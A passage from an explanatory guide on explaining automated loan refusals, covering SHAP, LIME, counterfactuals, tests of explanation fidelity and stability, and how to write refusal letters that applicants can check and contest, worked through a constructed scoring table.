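The lender must also decide which output to explain. SHAP could divide the refusal itself instead of the score, by counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. High debt tips the result in four of the six orders, so it gets two thirds of the refusal. Low income and the missed payment get one sixth each. Both calculations are correct, but debt stands out only when SHAP divides the refusal. An auditor needs to know which output and reference the lender used before she can check a letter based on SHAP.

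Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of inputs. That is impractical for a model with many inputs, so software has to estimate the values or use shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complex model in the neighbourhood of one person. The software:

1. creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant;
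2. has the lender's model score each one;
3. gives more weight to versions that closely resemble her;
4. fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted scores;
5. reports the simple model's largest coefficients as the reasons.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, z is an altered applicant, π(z) is the weight for resemblance, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

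In the constructed case, the altered applicants are the other rows of the eight-row table. If all eight rows have equal weight, the best linear model starts at 655 and deducts 40 points for low income, 50 for high debt and 50 for the missed payment. These deductions happen to equal the Shapley values. The linear model predicts 515 for the applicant, which is 5 points too high.

If only the applicant and the three versions with one mark removed have any weight, the best linear model starts at 670 and deducts 50, 60 and 50. It fits those four cases exactly and shows that debt is the only single mark worth more than the 55 points she needs. But it gives someone with no marks 670 points instead of 650. A narrow neighbourhood suits this applicant's question, while a wide one better describes the whole table.

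LIME has no rule for choosing the right width in every case, so the lender should record the width it used. With more inputs, the software has to pick altered applicants at random, so two runs can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The usual method is to search for the altered applicant x′ who is closest to the real applicant x among those the lender would approve:

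minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 565

The result of the search depends on the distance d. If d counts how many marks change, the answer in the constructed case is to remove high debt. Removing both low income and the missed payment would also work, giving a score of 610, but that takes two changes.

The applicant, however, cannot simply remove a mark. Her debt payments of €720 a month are 45% of her €1,600 income, and they count as high only above 40%. She would have qualified in either of these situations:

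- With debt payments of €640, which is €80 less, she would have been at 40%. The debt mark would have gone, and she would have scored 570.
- With an income of €1,800, which is €200 more, she would no longer have had a low income. Her debt payments would also have been exactly 40% of her income, so the debt mark would have gone too, and she would have scored 600.

The second result is consistent with the finding that she would score only 560 without the low-income mark, because that calculation left the debt mark in place. A real pay rise would have removed both. Software that treats the marks as independent would wrongly imply that earning more could not help her.

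Rudin points out that the best counterfactual is the one easiest for the applicant, and the lender rarely knows which one is easiest. Cutting €80 from her debt payments is the smaller change in euros, but working extra hours might be easier for her than refinancing a loan. Her circumstances may also change while she tries to follow the advice. A lender can avoid some of this guesswork by offering several options.

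### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten post hoc methods on how well they might support the Act's duties to explain. They started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the methods that appeared in at least ten surveys. They left out readable models that make the decisions themselves, such as scorecards, so their ranking cannot show whether a scorecard would be better than all ten.

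The researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT produced the first scores from their instructions, and the researchers then revised every score using the published literature. They did not run the methods on any lending data.

A legal expert among them worked out which properties each article of the Act requires. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86, which gives affected people a right to one, must name all the inputs that mattered and no others. It must also be short, and similar cases must get similar reasons. The article only partly requires resistance to deliberate manipulation, so that property counts for half. A method must also be able to explain individual decisions after they are made, which rules out one of the ten methods.

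The researchers grouped the properties into fidelity, robustness and complexity, converted the scores to a scale with a maximum of 1, and averaged the three groups. SHAP, for example, got 5 out of 5 on both fidelity properties, 4 on both robustness properties and 3 for brevity. Its overall score is therefore (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3, or 0.80. Their property scores give these results for Article 86:

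| Method | What it produces | Fidelity | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each input's share of the output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short rule that is enough for the result | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules weighted with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | Minimal facts that must be present or absent | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
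| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple local model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LIME came last of the nine eligible methods. SHAP also came first for the information that providers must give deployers and for technical documentation.

The ranking did not change when the researchers raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2. But they did not test changes to the property scores, which matter more. They gave SHAP 5s for fidelity on the assumption that it uses exact Shapley values, and they acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful. If an approximate version scored 3s instead, its overall score would fall to 0.67, slightly behind Anchors. Giving brevity twice the weight of the other groups would also put Anchors first, by 0.76 to 0.75.

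Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. A lender should heed this warning, because Article 86 also requires an account of the system's role in the decision, and no method on the list provides one. The ranking also does not measure whether the applicant learns what she wanted to know. SHAP has the best score, but in the constructed case it assigns −50 each to high debt and the missed payment, so she could not tell which of them kept her from getting the loan.

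### Which method answers which question

It is useful to choose a method by the question the reader is asking. The ICO recommends combining several tools. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision and mostly interest customers, from global ones, which cover a model's general behaviour and mostly interest developers, validators and regulators.

| Reader and question | Suitable method | Answer in the constructed case | What to watch for |
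|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant: what would have changed the result? | Counterfactual explanation | Debt payments €80 lower, or income €200 higher | Inputs that change together, and changes she cannot make |
| Applicant: what counted against me? | SHAP on the score | Low income −40, high debt −50, missed payment −50 | The choice of reference |
| Loan officer: which facts were enough for a refusal? | Anchors | High debt and a missed payment, whatever the income | Other rules may also be enough |
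| Loan officer: how would small changes affect this score? | LIME with a narrow neighbourhood | Debt matters most, at 60 points | The answer may not hold for other applicants |
| Validator: how does the model treat high debt in general? | Partial dependence and individual conditional expectation plots | An average loss of 45 points, if a quarter of applicants have low incomes | The average hides differences between groups |

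A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes as one input changes. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each applicant. In the constructed case, the second plot would show that high debt lowers most people's scores by 40 points but lowers the scores of people with low incomes by 60. A validator who saw only the average drop of 45 points would miss the joint deduction.

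An auditor may need any of these answers, along with the settings that produced them. If two methods give different reasons for the same refusal, she should first check whether they were used to answer different questions. In the constructed case, SHAP and the counterfactual give different results for the importance of the missed payment, and both results are correct.

The lender's table makes most of these methods unnecessary, because anyone can read the deductions from it. But the deductions don't show that €80 a month would have been enough, so even a lender with a fully readable model still has to work out the counterfactual for each applicant.

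## Testing whether the reasons match the model

If a lender uses a scoring table to decide on applications, an auditor can check the reasons in a refusal letter by adding up the deductions. The reasons for a neural network's decision come from a post hoc method, which may describe the network wrongly. A letter that cites high debt will sound right to most readers because lenders do care about debt, even if the network didn't rely on it in this case.

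Checking whether an explanation sounds plausible is a poor test of whether it matches the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained the same type of model twice on breast cancer data, once with the real diagnoses and once with random labels. The model trained on real diagnoses was right 96% of the time and the other 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

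### The lack of an agreed ground truth

Ideally, an auditor would compare an explanation with the model's real reasons. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, even for an expert who can inspect the whole model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that no measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete is universally accepted. Sovrano and colleagues had to score explanation methods by judgement for much the same reason.

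The difficulty arises even with the constructed scoring table, which is fully visible. SHAP splits the joint deduction equally by convention, and nothing in the table makes that split more correct than any other.

Other statements about the table are either true or false. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with debt payments €80 a month lower, anyone who can use the table can check this. An auditor should find and test the statements of this kind in an explanation. For the rest, the auditor can only check that the lender chose a convention in advance and kept to it.

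### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. The usual measure of its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same result:

agreement = cases where g(x) = f(x) / all cases tested

Here f is the lender's model and g is the surrogate. Suppose the example lender replaces its table with a neural network, fits a new table as a surrogate to imitate the network, and takes the reasons it gives in its letters from the surrogate. An auditor then tests the surrogate on 200 of the network's refusals.

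| Refusals tested (constructed case) | Number | Surrogate also refuses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| The 40 nearest the threshold | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| The other 160 | 160 | 158 | 99% |

Ten of the 12 disagreements are among the 40 applicants nearest the threshold. Explanations matter most to these people, because correcting one error or paying off one debt might get them the loan. In all 12 cases, the lender explains a refusal with reasons from a surrogate that predicts approval.

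The lender might report only the 94%. Even the 75% is uncertain, since with 40 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The sample also contains no approvals, so a surrogate that refused everybody would agree with the network on all 200 cases.

A better control objective would be: "Among applicants within 20 points of the threshold, the surrogate matches the network in at least 95% of approvals and at least 95% of refusals." An auditor could test this on a few hundred recent decisions of each kind.

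Averages can hide bad explanations in other ways too. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, propose a measure for methods such as LIME and Anchors, which describe a model only in a region around one person. They define the local loss as the share of people in that region for whom the description and the model give different results:

L(x) = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in the region around x]

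The auditor then chooses a tolerance and reports the share of applicants whose local loss reaches it. Suppose method A is wrong for 5% of each applicant's neighbours. Method B makes no errors for 90 applicants in 100 but is wrong for half the neighbours of each of the other ten. Both have an average loss of 5%, but with a tolerance of 10%, method A fails for no applicants and method B fails for one in ten.

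The auditor also has to check how large the regions are. If a region contains only the applicant, the loss is zero but the description is useless.

High agreement shows that the surrogate predicts the model's decisions for people like those in the test. But as Rudin objects, the two may reach those decisions for different reasons. Bordt and colleagues found that a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave the same prediction for 94% of patients in a set of diabetes records. Even when the models agreed on a patient, their SHAP explanations could differ.

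### Changing a named factor

If a letter names a factor as a reason, changing that factor should change the model's output. The measure is the size of the change:

Δᵢ = f(x with factor i changed) − f(x)

Suppose the constructed lender uses its original table and sends the applicant a letter naming only high debt and the missed payment. Removing high debt raises her score by 60 points, and removing the missed payment raises it by 50, so both reasons are real. The auditor should then change the factors the letter leaves out. Removing low income also raises the score by 50 points, so the letter omits a factor that mattered as much as the missed payment.

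Sovrano and colleagues treat these as separate parts of fidelity. An explanation should not cite factors that did not influence the output (false positives) or leave out factors that did (false negatives). The constructed letter has no false positives, but it has false negatives, which a lender will never find if it tests only the factors in its letters.

A pass shows that the output depended on the factor for this applicant, but not what happens when several factors change together or whether the lender was right to use the factor. The altered applicant may also be one who could not exist. For example, a tester might remove the constructed applicant's low-income mark but leave the high-debt mark, even though a real pay rise would have removed both.

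*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an older variant called Remove and Retrain. The tester trains the model with and without the factors that an explanation ranks highest, then compares the results. An auditor should be cautious with this test because the retrained model is not the one that refused the applicant.

### Small changes and repeated runs

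An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when the input changes slightly, or when someone runs the same method again on the same person. One measure is the Jaccard distance between the sets of leading reasons, A and B:

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If one run gives low income, high debt and a missed payment, and another replaces low income with a short credit history, the runs share two of the four reasons, so the distance is 0.5.

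An explanation can change sharply after a small change in the input and still be correct. In the constructed case, an applicant with a missed payment, an income of €1,799 and debt payments of €720 has all three marks. If her income is one euro higher, she has only the mark for the missed payment. The distance between the two sets of reasons is 0.67, but both explanations are true because the table changes abruptly at that point. An auditor should therefore check whether the model's output jumped too.

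Repeated runs are a cleaner test because neither the model nor the applicant changes. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* on versions of SHAP that estimate values from random samples. They used four datasets, two of them about credit, and five types of model. For each person, they ran SHAP five times, each time with a different comparison sample of 100 people, and compared every pair of runs.

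In one example from German credit data, the model rejected a loan application with high confidence. One run of SHAP gave the main factors as the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. Another run gave savings, the checking account and credit history.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. With FT-Transformer, a type of neural network, the leading factor kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs on the German credit data and on a diabetes dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers, the leading factor differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. A newer sampling method reduced that to 32.0%. Both rates are very high for an applicant whose letter gives one main reason.

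A lender could easily miss this by choosing the wrong measure. Hwang and colleagues also measured how much the numerical values changed between runs. The share of comparisons in which the change exceeded a reference level based on random variation rounded to 0% on every dataset. The values changed only slightly, but many were so close together that a small change altered their order.

Explanations were generally more stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, but the pattern was reversed for several types of model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, so a model's confidence did not reliably indicate a stable explanation either.

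If a lender fixes the random seed, repeated runs may match perfectly, which helps an auditor reproduce a letter but is no evidence of stability. To test stability, she should vary the seed. Even stable explanations may not match the model. Hwang and colleagues summarised the comparison group with K-Means, which made the runs much more consistent, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations had leading factors that differed substantially from those calculated with the full training data. The researchers do not call all of this error, since a summarised group defines a slightly different question.

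They recommend reporting the results of several runs instead of one. The extra computing time looks manageable for refusal letters. Running the explanation method once for each of 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person, so five runs would take less than a minute per applicant.

### Agreement between methods

Auditors can also compare the results of different explanation methods. In an early study of disagreement between methods, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which factors ranked highest, their order, and the direction of their effects, but nearly all thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

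The researchers turned these concerns into six measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The share of the top k factors that both methods include |
| Rank agreement | The share that also have the same position |
| Sign agreement | The share that also have the same direction |
| Signed rank agreement | The share that match in both position and direction |
| Rank correlation | The overall order of a chosen set of factors |
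| Pairwise rank agreement | The share of pairs that both methods put in the same order |

They then applied six methods to four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal justice records, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank factors high when the other ranked them low. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with more factors, but LIME and a version of SHAP had 95% feature agreement on images.

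In a separate online study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the constructed case, SHAP ranks high debt and the missed payment equally and puts low income last, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood puts high debt first and ranks the other two equally. Both describe the table correctly, but if ties count as a separate answer, they agree on only one of the three pairs, ranking high debt above low income.

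Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence too, because two methods can miss the same thing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. If a lender has trained its model so that explanation methods agree, an auditor can't count their agreement as independent confirmation, because it is partly a result of that training.

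### What a person can learn from a local explanation

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may be of little use. If a lender tells an applicant that the model refused her because its output was a refusal, the statement is true, but she learns nothing from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define more precisely what such an explanation lacks.

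Before the explanation, the applicant knows only the model's output for her, and many possible models would have produced it. The researchers call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways those models might treat other cases. This is a reasonable minimum, since an applicant who plans to reduce her debts needs to know how the model would treat her with less debt.

They proved that the answer depends on what the recipient already knows about the model:

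| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if she also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, the local slope of the score | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor, a rule that fits most similar cases | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
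| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited, or no closer change would have worked |

These results hold even if the lender is honest and calculates everything exactly. They also hold for any finite number of explanations, so applicants who pooled their SHAP values would face the same problem. SHAP can be uninformative even for an additive model if the functions it adds together can be arbitrarily complicated.

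The standard is strict because it covers only what a person can rule out with certainty. Someone who assumes that credit models are fairly smooth may still make good guesses from an uninformative explanation. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can help people explore data or find bugs, but think they are a problem where people need to rely on them.

A lender can often fix this by adding a guarantee. In the constructed case, suppose it tells the applicant that debt payments of €640 a month would have been enough. That doesn't tell her whether €630 would have been enough too. The lender should add that, if nothing else had changed, any lower amount would also have been enough and no smaller reduction would have worked. Both statements are true of the table. A lender using a neural network would have to show that they are true of its model before giving the same guarantee.

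An informative explanation may still give an applicant no grounds to overturn a refusal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) considers an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This is odd and suggests that the model is wrong about somebody, but the mistake may concern people who ask for larger loans, and her own refusal may be correct. The paper shows that counterfactuals and Anchors have the same limitation, even when the recipient's common sense about lending is right.

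They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards:

- **Wrong facts that affected the result.** In the constructed case, the applicant would get the loan if her debt payments were really €640. Proving that the missed payment was not hers would not be enough.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models with equally good support would have approved her. A lender that kept the models it rejected can check this.
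- **Evidence that the model ignored.** She might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which would overrule a prediction based on her present income.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU already have some legal rights to these kinds of evidence. Even a completely faithful SHAP or LIME explanation would omit most of it.

### When the lender and the applicant have opposed interests

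Bordt and colleagues think the explainer's incentives are a more fundamental problem than inaccurate methods. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get, but a lender explaining a refusal has an incentive to give one that the applicant cannot use against it. Bordt and colleagues call the developers' situation cooperative and the lender's adversarial, and argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable in adversarial situations.

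Their argument relies on there being no single true reason for a decision. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They also compared two models of similar accuracy, 76% and 74%. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical person under one model also worked under the other. A lender therefore has many defensible explanations to choose from, and the applicant cannot tell why it chose the one she received. The lender can also make an explanation look acceptable while the model decides on other grounds.

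They argue that inspection does not make the explanations useful. An examiner can check them only by running the model, and an examiner who can run it would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination. They conclude that in adversarial settings these explanations are either trivial or harmful, because people may believe that an unjustified decision was justified.

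Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg later supported part of this argument with a proof. They considered an auditor or group of applicants who can see only a random sample of decisions with their explanations. Checking an explanation requires other people from the region it describes. If each region contains one applicant in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain an average of 0.1 applicants per region. When there are many inputs, the regions are often so small that checking an explanation would require an impractical number of cases. The proof does not cover SHAP, which does not describe a definite region.

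The best reply is to accept much of this but give the auditor more access and the lender less choice. A regulator, or the lender's own policy, can fix the method, the comparison group and the settings before anyone applies, so the lender cannot pick a convenient explanation for each refusal. An auditor with access to the model can create as many similar applicants as she needs, instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg themselves see an auditor with greater access as the only way forward.

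The explanations are still needed when an auditor has access to the model. Testing the model for discrimination would not show whether a letter told one applicant the truth about her debt payments. She needs that information whatever the auditor finds about the model as a whole, and the auditor can check it by running the model with the lower figure.

This reply is convincing for statements about the model that are either true or false. It is weaker for attributions, because setting a convention makes them consistent but doesn't make them the only correct ones. The lender also still chooses the model, and Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner would struggle to show that one accurate model was a less proper choice than another.

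The reply also doesn't help an applicant who has only a letter and no auditor to check it. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to misrepresent, although they knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposing interests. With the constructed table and a copy of her file, the applicant could at least calculate the 510 herself.

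## Writing reasons that the affected person can use

Few refused applicants will recalculate their own scores, even if the lender sends them its scoring table, so most depend on the wording of the lender's letter. They may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different answer next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the last two aims by time. Contesting concerns a past decision, while seeking "recourse", or a way to a better result, concerns a future one. Freiesleben and colleagues add that someone who contests a decision thinks it is wrong, while someone who seeks recourse accepts it as correct.

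A letter that serves one of these aims can fail another. In the constructed case, the lender could accurately tell the applicant that debt payments €80 a month lower would have been enough for approval, without mentioning the missed payment. She would then have no chance to object that the missed payment was not hers. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data. They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own changes on the model, so that an applicant who found a wrong figure could check whether it had affected the decision.

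### From deductions to sentences

The lender first has to select the reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several tests of whether an explanation matches a model, and two of them can help with this choice. Sufficiency is a test of whether the named facts would produce the result on their own, and comprehensiveness is a test of whether removing them would change it.

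| Facts named (constructed case) | Score with only these marks | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 600, approved | 560, refused |
| High debt | 610, approved | 570, approved |
| High debt and missed payment | 560, refused | 620, approved |
| All three marks | 510, refused | 650, approved |

A letter that named only the missed payment would fail both tests. One that named only high debt would show the applicant what to change but would not explain the refusal, because the lender approves people whose only mark is high debt. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so a lender should decide in advance which test an explanation must pass. Here the explanations in the last two rows pass both, and with only three marks to list, the lender has no good reason to leave one out.

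Leaving out a reason does the most harm when each reason alone is enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a hypothetical family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact rules it out. A language model's explanation covers only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

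Arunkumar V tested how 20 language models explained refusals under seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, a person who changed everything the explanation cited would still have been refused. Telling the models to name every rule helped all 14 open models that had given usable reasons less than 90% of the time. Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or say that more than one applies.

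Next, the lender has to put each reason into ordinary words. A person who has never been late with an instalment may not understand why the scoring table labels her "High debt". She can check a statement such as "Your debt payments are 45% of your income, and we deduct points above 40%". The ICO's *Task 4*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, warns that most models find correlations rather than causes. The lender may therefore write that it deducts points for a missed payment, but not that the missed payment shows she would fail to repay.

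The ICO also wants staff to check whether a correlation makes sense for the individual concerned. In its example, a model rejects a job candidate because of a long period of unemployment, which she spent caring for her family. Plain wording would make that reason easier to understand but no more relevant to her.

Each fact then needs a source and a date. The UK ICO's draft guidance on solely automated decisions, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), requires information about the particular decision, not a repeat of the privacy notice. For a loan, it suggests the applicant might need to know which data the lender processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The lender should also tell the applicant if another organisation's data influenced the result. In the constructed case, the debt figure and the missed payment came from a credit report, so the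 applicant may have to ask the credit agency to correct them.

The remaining steps are to state what would have changed the result, what staff did, and how to get a review. If an officer played a real part in the decision, the ICO expects the letter to give the officer's reasons too. "A member of our team reviewed your application" does not give any. The reviewer must be able to change the decision. The lender's own spot checks do not count as a review, because the applicant must be able to request one herself. Under the draft guidance, the lender has one month to act on her request, or up to three if the case is complex.

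Including all this could make the letter long. The ICO's *Task 6* recommends layering explanations, with the most relevant first and the rest easy to reach. It also describes an explanation as the start of a conversation, so people should be able to discuss the decision with a competent human.

### Four versions of one refusal

The constructed lender could begin with a stock phrase:

> We are unable to offer you a loan because your application did not meet our lending criteria.

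If a lender gives a reason that is true of everyone it refuses, the applicant cannot tell from it what counted against her, whether the lender had its facts right, or what to do next.

At the other extreme, the lender could send the whole formula:

> Score = 650 − 30L − 40H − 50M − 20(L × H). L is 1 if monthly income is below €1,800, H is 1 if debt payments exceed 40% of income, and M is 1 if a payment was missed. Otherwise each is 0. We approve scores of 565 or more.

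A reader comfortable with algebra could work out every possible result from this formula. But it contains none of the applicant's own data, so she cannot check whether the lender entered her income correctly. A bare formula also does not meet the EU Court of Justice's standard.

Many lenders use something closer to a ranked list:

> The main reasons for our decision, in order of importance, were a missed payment, a high level of debt, and low income.

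The reasons are ordered by the size of the three separate deductions, and every reason is real. The applicant at least learns that her file shows a missed payment. But she would naturally start with the first item, and if she spent months getting it removed, the lender would refuse her again. The list gives her no reason to start with the second item instead. Ranking by Shapley value would not help, because debt and the missed payment have the same value.

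Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found that lists of this kind often leave people with nothing to act on. They trained credit models on three public datasets and listed the four factors with the highest SHAP or LIME scores for each refused person. They then checked whether changing any one listed factor, within realistic limits, could have led to approval. For logistic regression models, these are the shares of lists on which no single factor would have helped:

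| Dataset | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| German credit | 100% | 91.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 46.8% | 65.5% |

Some of these people could have succeeded by changing two or more factors together, but others had no realistic way to change the result. On the home equity data, this second group made up 22.2% of the people the model refused, yet SHAP and LIME still produced four reasons for each of them.

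A list of reasons without amounts or directions can also mislead people. Using a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 for whom changing income alone would lead to approval only if it fell by at least 581. Someone who saw "income" on a refusal letter would be unlikely to guess that. The required decrease is also a reason to question the model, but the applicant could do so only if the lender disclosed it.

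They propose listing only factors that could change the result on their own. For the constructed applicant, these would be debt and income. This list gives better advice than the ranked one, but it omits the missed payment, the entry she is most likely to want to dispute. They also suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people who cannot change the result. Those people may still have grounds to contest it, and American law entitles them to reasons. It is safer for the letter to explain first what counted and then, separately, what would have helped.

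Writing the ranked list as prose does not solve the problem. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a loan refusal, written by a language model, that reports the SHAP results correctly. The applicant learns that his loan's 48-month term counted against him most, and that approved applicants average about 18 months. The letter does not establish that any shorter loan would have been approved, but he might mistake the average for a threshold and ask for 18 months.

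The fourth version gives the constructed applicant her data, the changes that would have been enough, and a route to review:

> We have refused your loan application of 14 September. Our scoring system gave it 510 points, and we require 565. These facts lowered your score:
>
> - **Debt payments:** €720 a month, which is 45% of your income (credit report, 14 September). We deduct 40 points above 40%.
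> - **Income:** €1,600 a month (August payslip). We deduct 30 points below €1,800, and 20 more if debt payments are also above 40% of income.
> - **Missed payment:** one, in March 2026 (same credit report). We deduct 50 points.
>
> If nothing else had changed, debt payments of €640 a month or less, or an income of €1,800 a month or more, would have been enough for approval. Removing the missed payment alone would not have been enough. Our rules may change before you apply again.
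>
> A loan officer read your file and could have overruled the score, but found no other income to take into account. We did not consider your savings or your record of paying rent.
>
> If a fact is wrong or we have missed something important, you can call or write to our review team at the address below. An officer who has not seen your case, and who can change the decision, will reply within a month.

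She can understand this without algebra, check each fact against her own papers, and see that disputing the missed payment will not get her this loan. The sentence about savings and rent is there because she can't object to an omission she doesn't know about.

### When accurate advice is no use

Suppose the applicant's debt payments are fixed instalments that she cannot refinance, and she cannot work more hours because she looks after her father. Both targets in the fourth letter are accurate, but she cannot reach either. The letter still helps her avoid a second application that would fail. Her best chance is now the review, where an officer could consider her rent record.

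Some reasons can help a person contest a decision even if they don help them plan what to change. In a sample scenario from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a bank refuses a customer, Cora, a loan of $14,318. In one version of the feedback, the bank tells her it would have refused her even $1,397 because she is 57. Cora cannot become younger, but she now has good reason to ask whether the bank is discriminating against her. A lender that tried to be helpful by removing every unchangeable fact from its letters would hide these grounds for a challenge.

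Some experimental evidence supports Rudin's point that a lender rarely knows which change is easiest. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the mathematically closest option in only 63.81% of cases. The sample is small, but the result favours offering two options, as the fourth letter does.

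Advice can also go out of date. With debt payments of €640, the applicant would score 570, 5 points above the threshold. If the lender raised the threshold by 10 points before she applied again, she would be refused even though she had reduced her debts. The lender could promise to honour its stated targets for six months, or at least warn her that they may change, as the letter does.

An auditor can test the advice without any readers. A suitable control objective is "When someone enters the changes described in a letter into the scoring table that produced the refusal, the result is an approval." The auditor could pick fifty letters and try each suggested change. Arunkumar V asked three small language models to tell people exactly what to change, then tested the advice in much the same way. It worked as written in only 17% to 21% of explanations. Checking that the stated reasons were true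 would not have revealed this.

### What readers do with explanations

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on credit explanations. The researchers recruited 8,860 British adults online and showed each five invented credit applications. An algorithm had decided two correctly and wrongly refused the other three. Participants saw each applicant's true details, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

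The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second named only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the first group's results and the other groups' differences from them in percentage points.

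| Outcome | Data list | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged all types of decision correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on a single factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged failure to consider a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
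| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explanations of how the algorithm worked taught people which factor mattered most, but also made them more confident and worse at spotting bad rules. In one scenario, the algorithm refused a person with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collection accounts. Adding the exact rule to the combined explanation reduced the share of people who challenged this decision from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that readers who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is sensible, but they had not designed the experiment to test this.

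Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results do not show that explanations are worse than no explanation. Participants knew that the algorithm could make mistakes and had the correct details beside the explanation, whereas a real applicant may not suspect an error and has to find her own payslip. Participants therefore probably spotted wrong data more often than a lender's customers would.

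The result raises doubts about the fourth letter, which states the lender's thresholds. The letter's sentence about what the lender did not consider is meant to keep one benefit of the data list, but whether it does needs to be tested.

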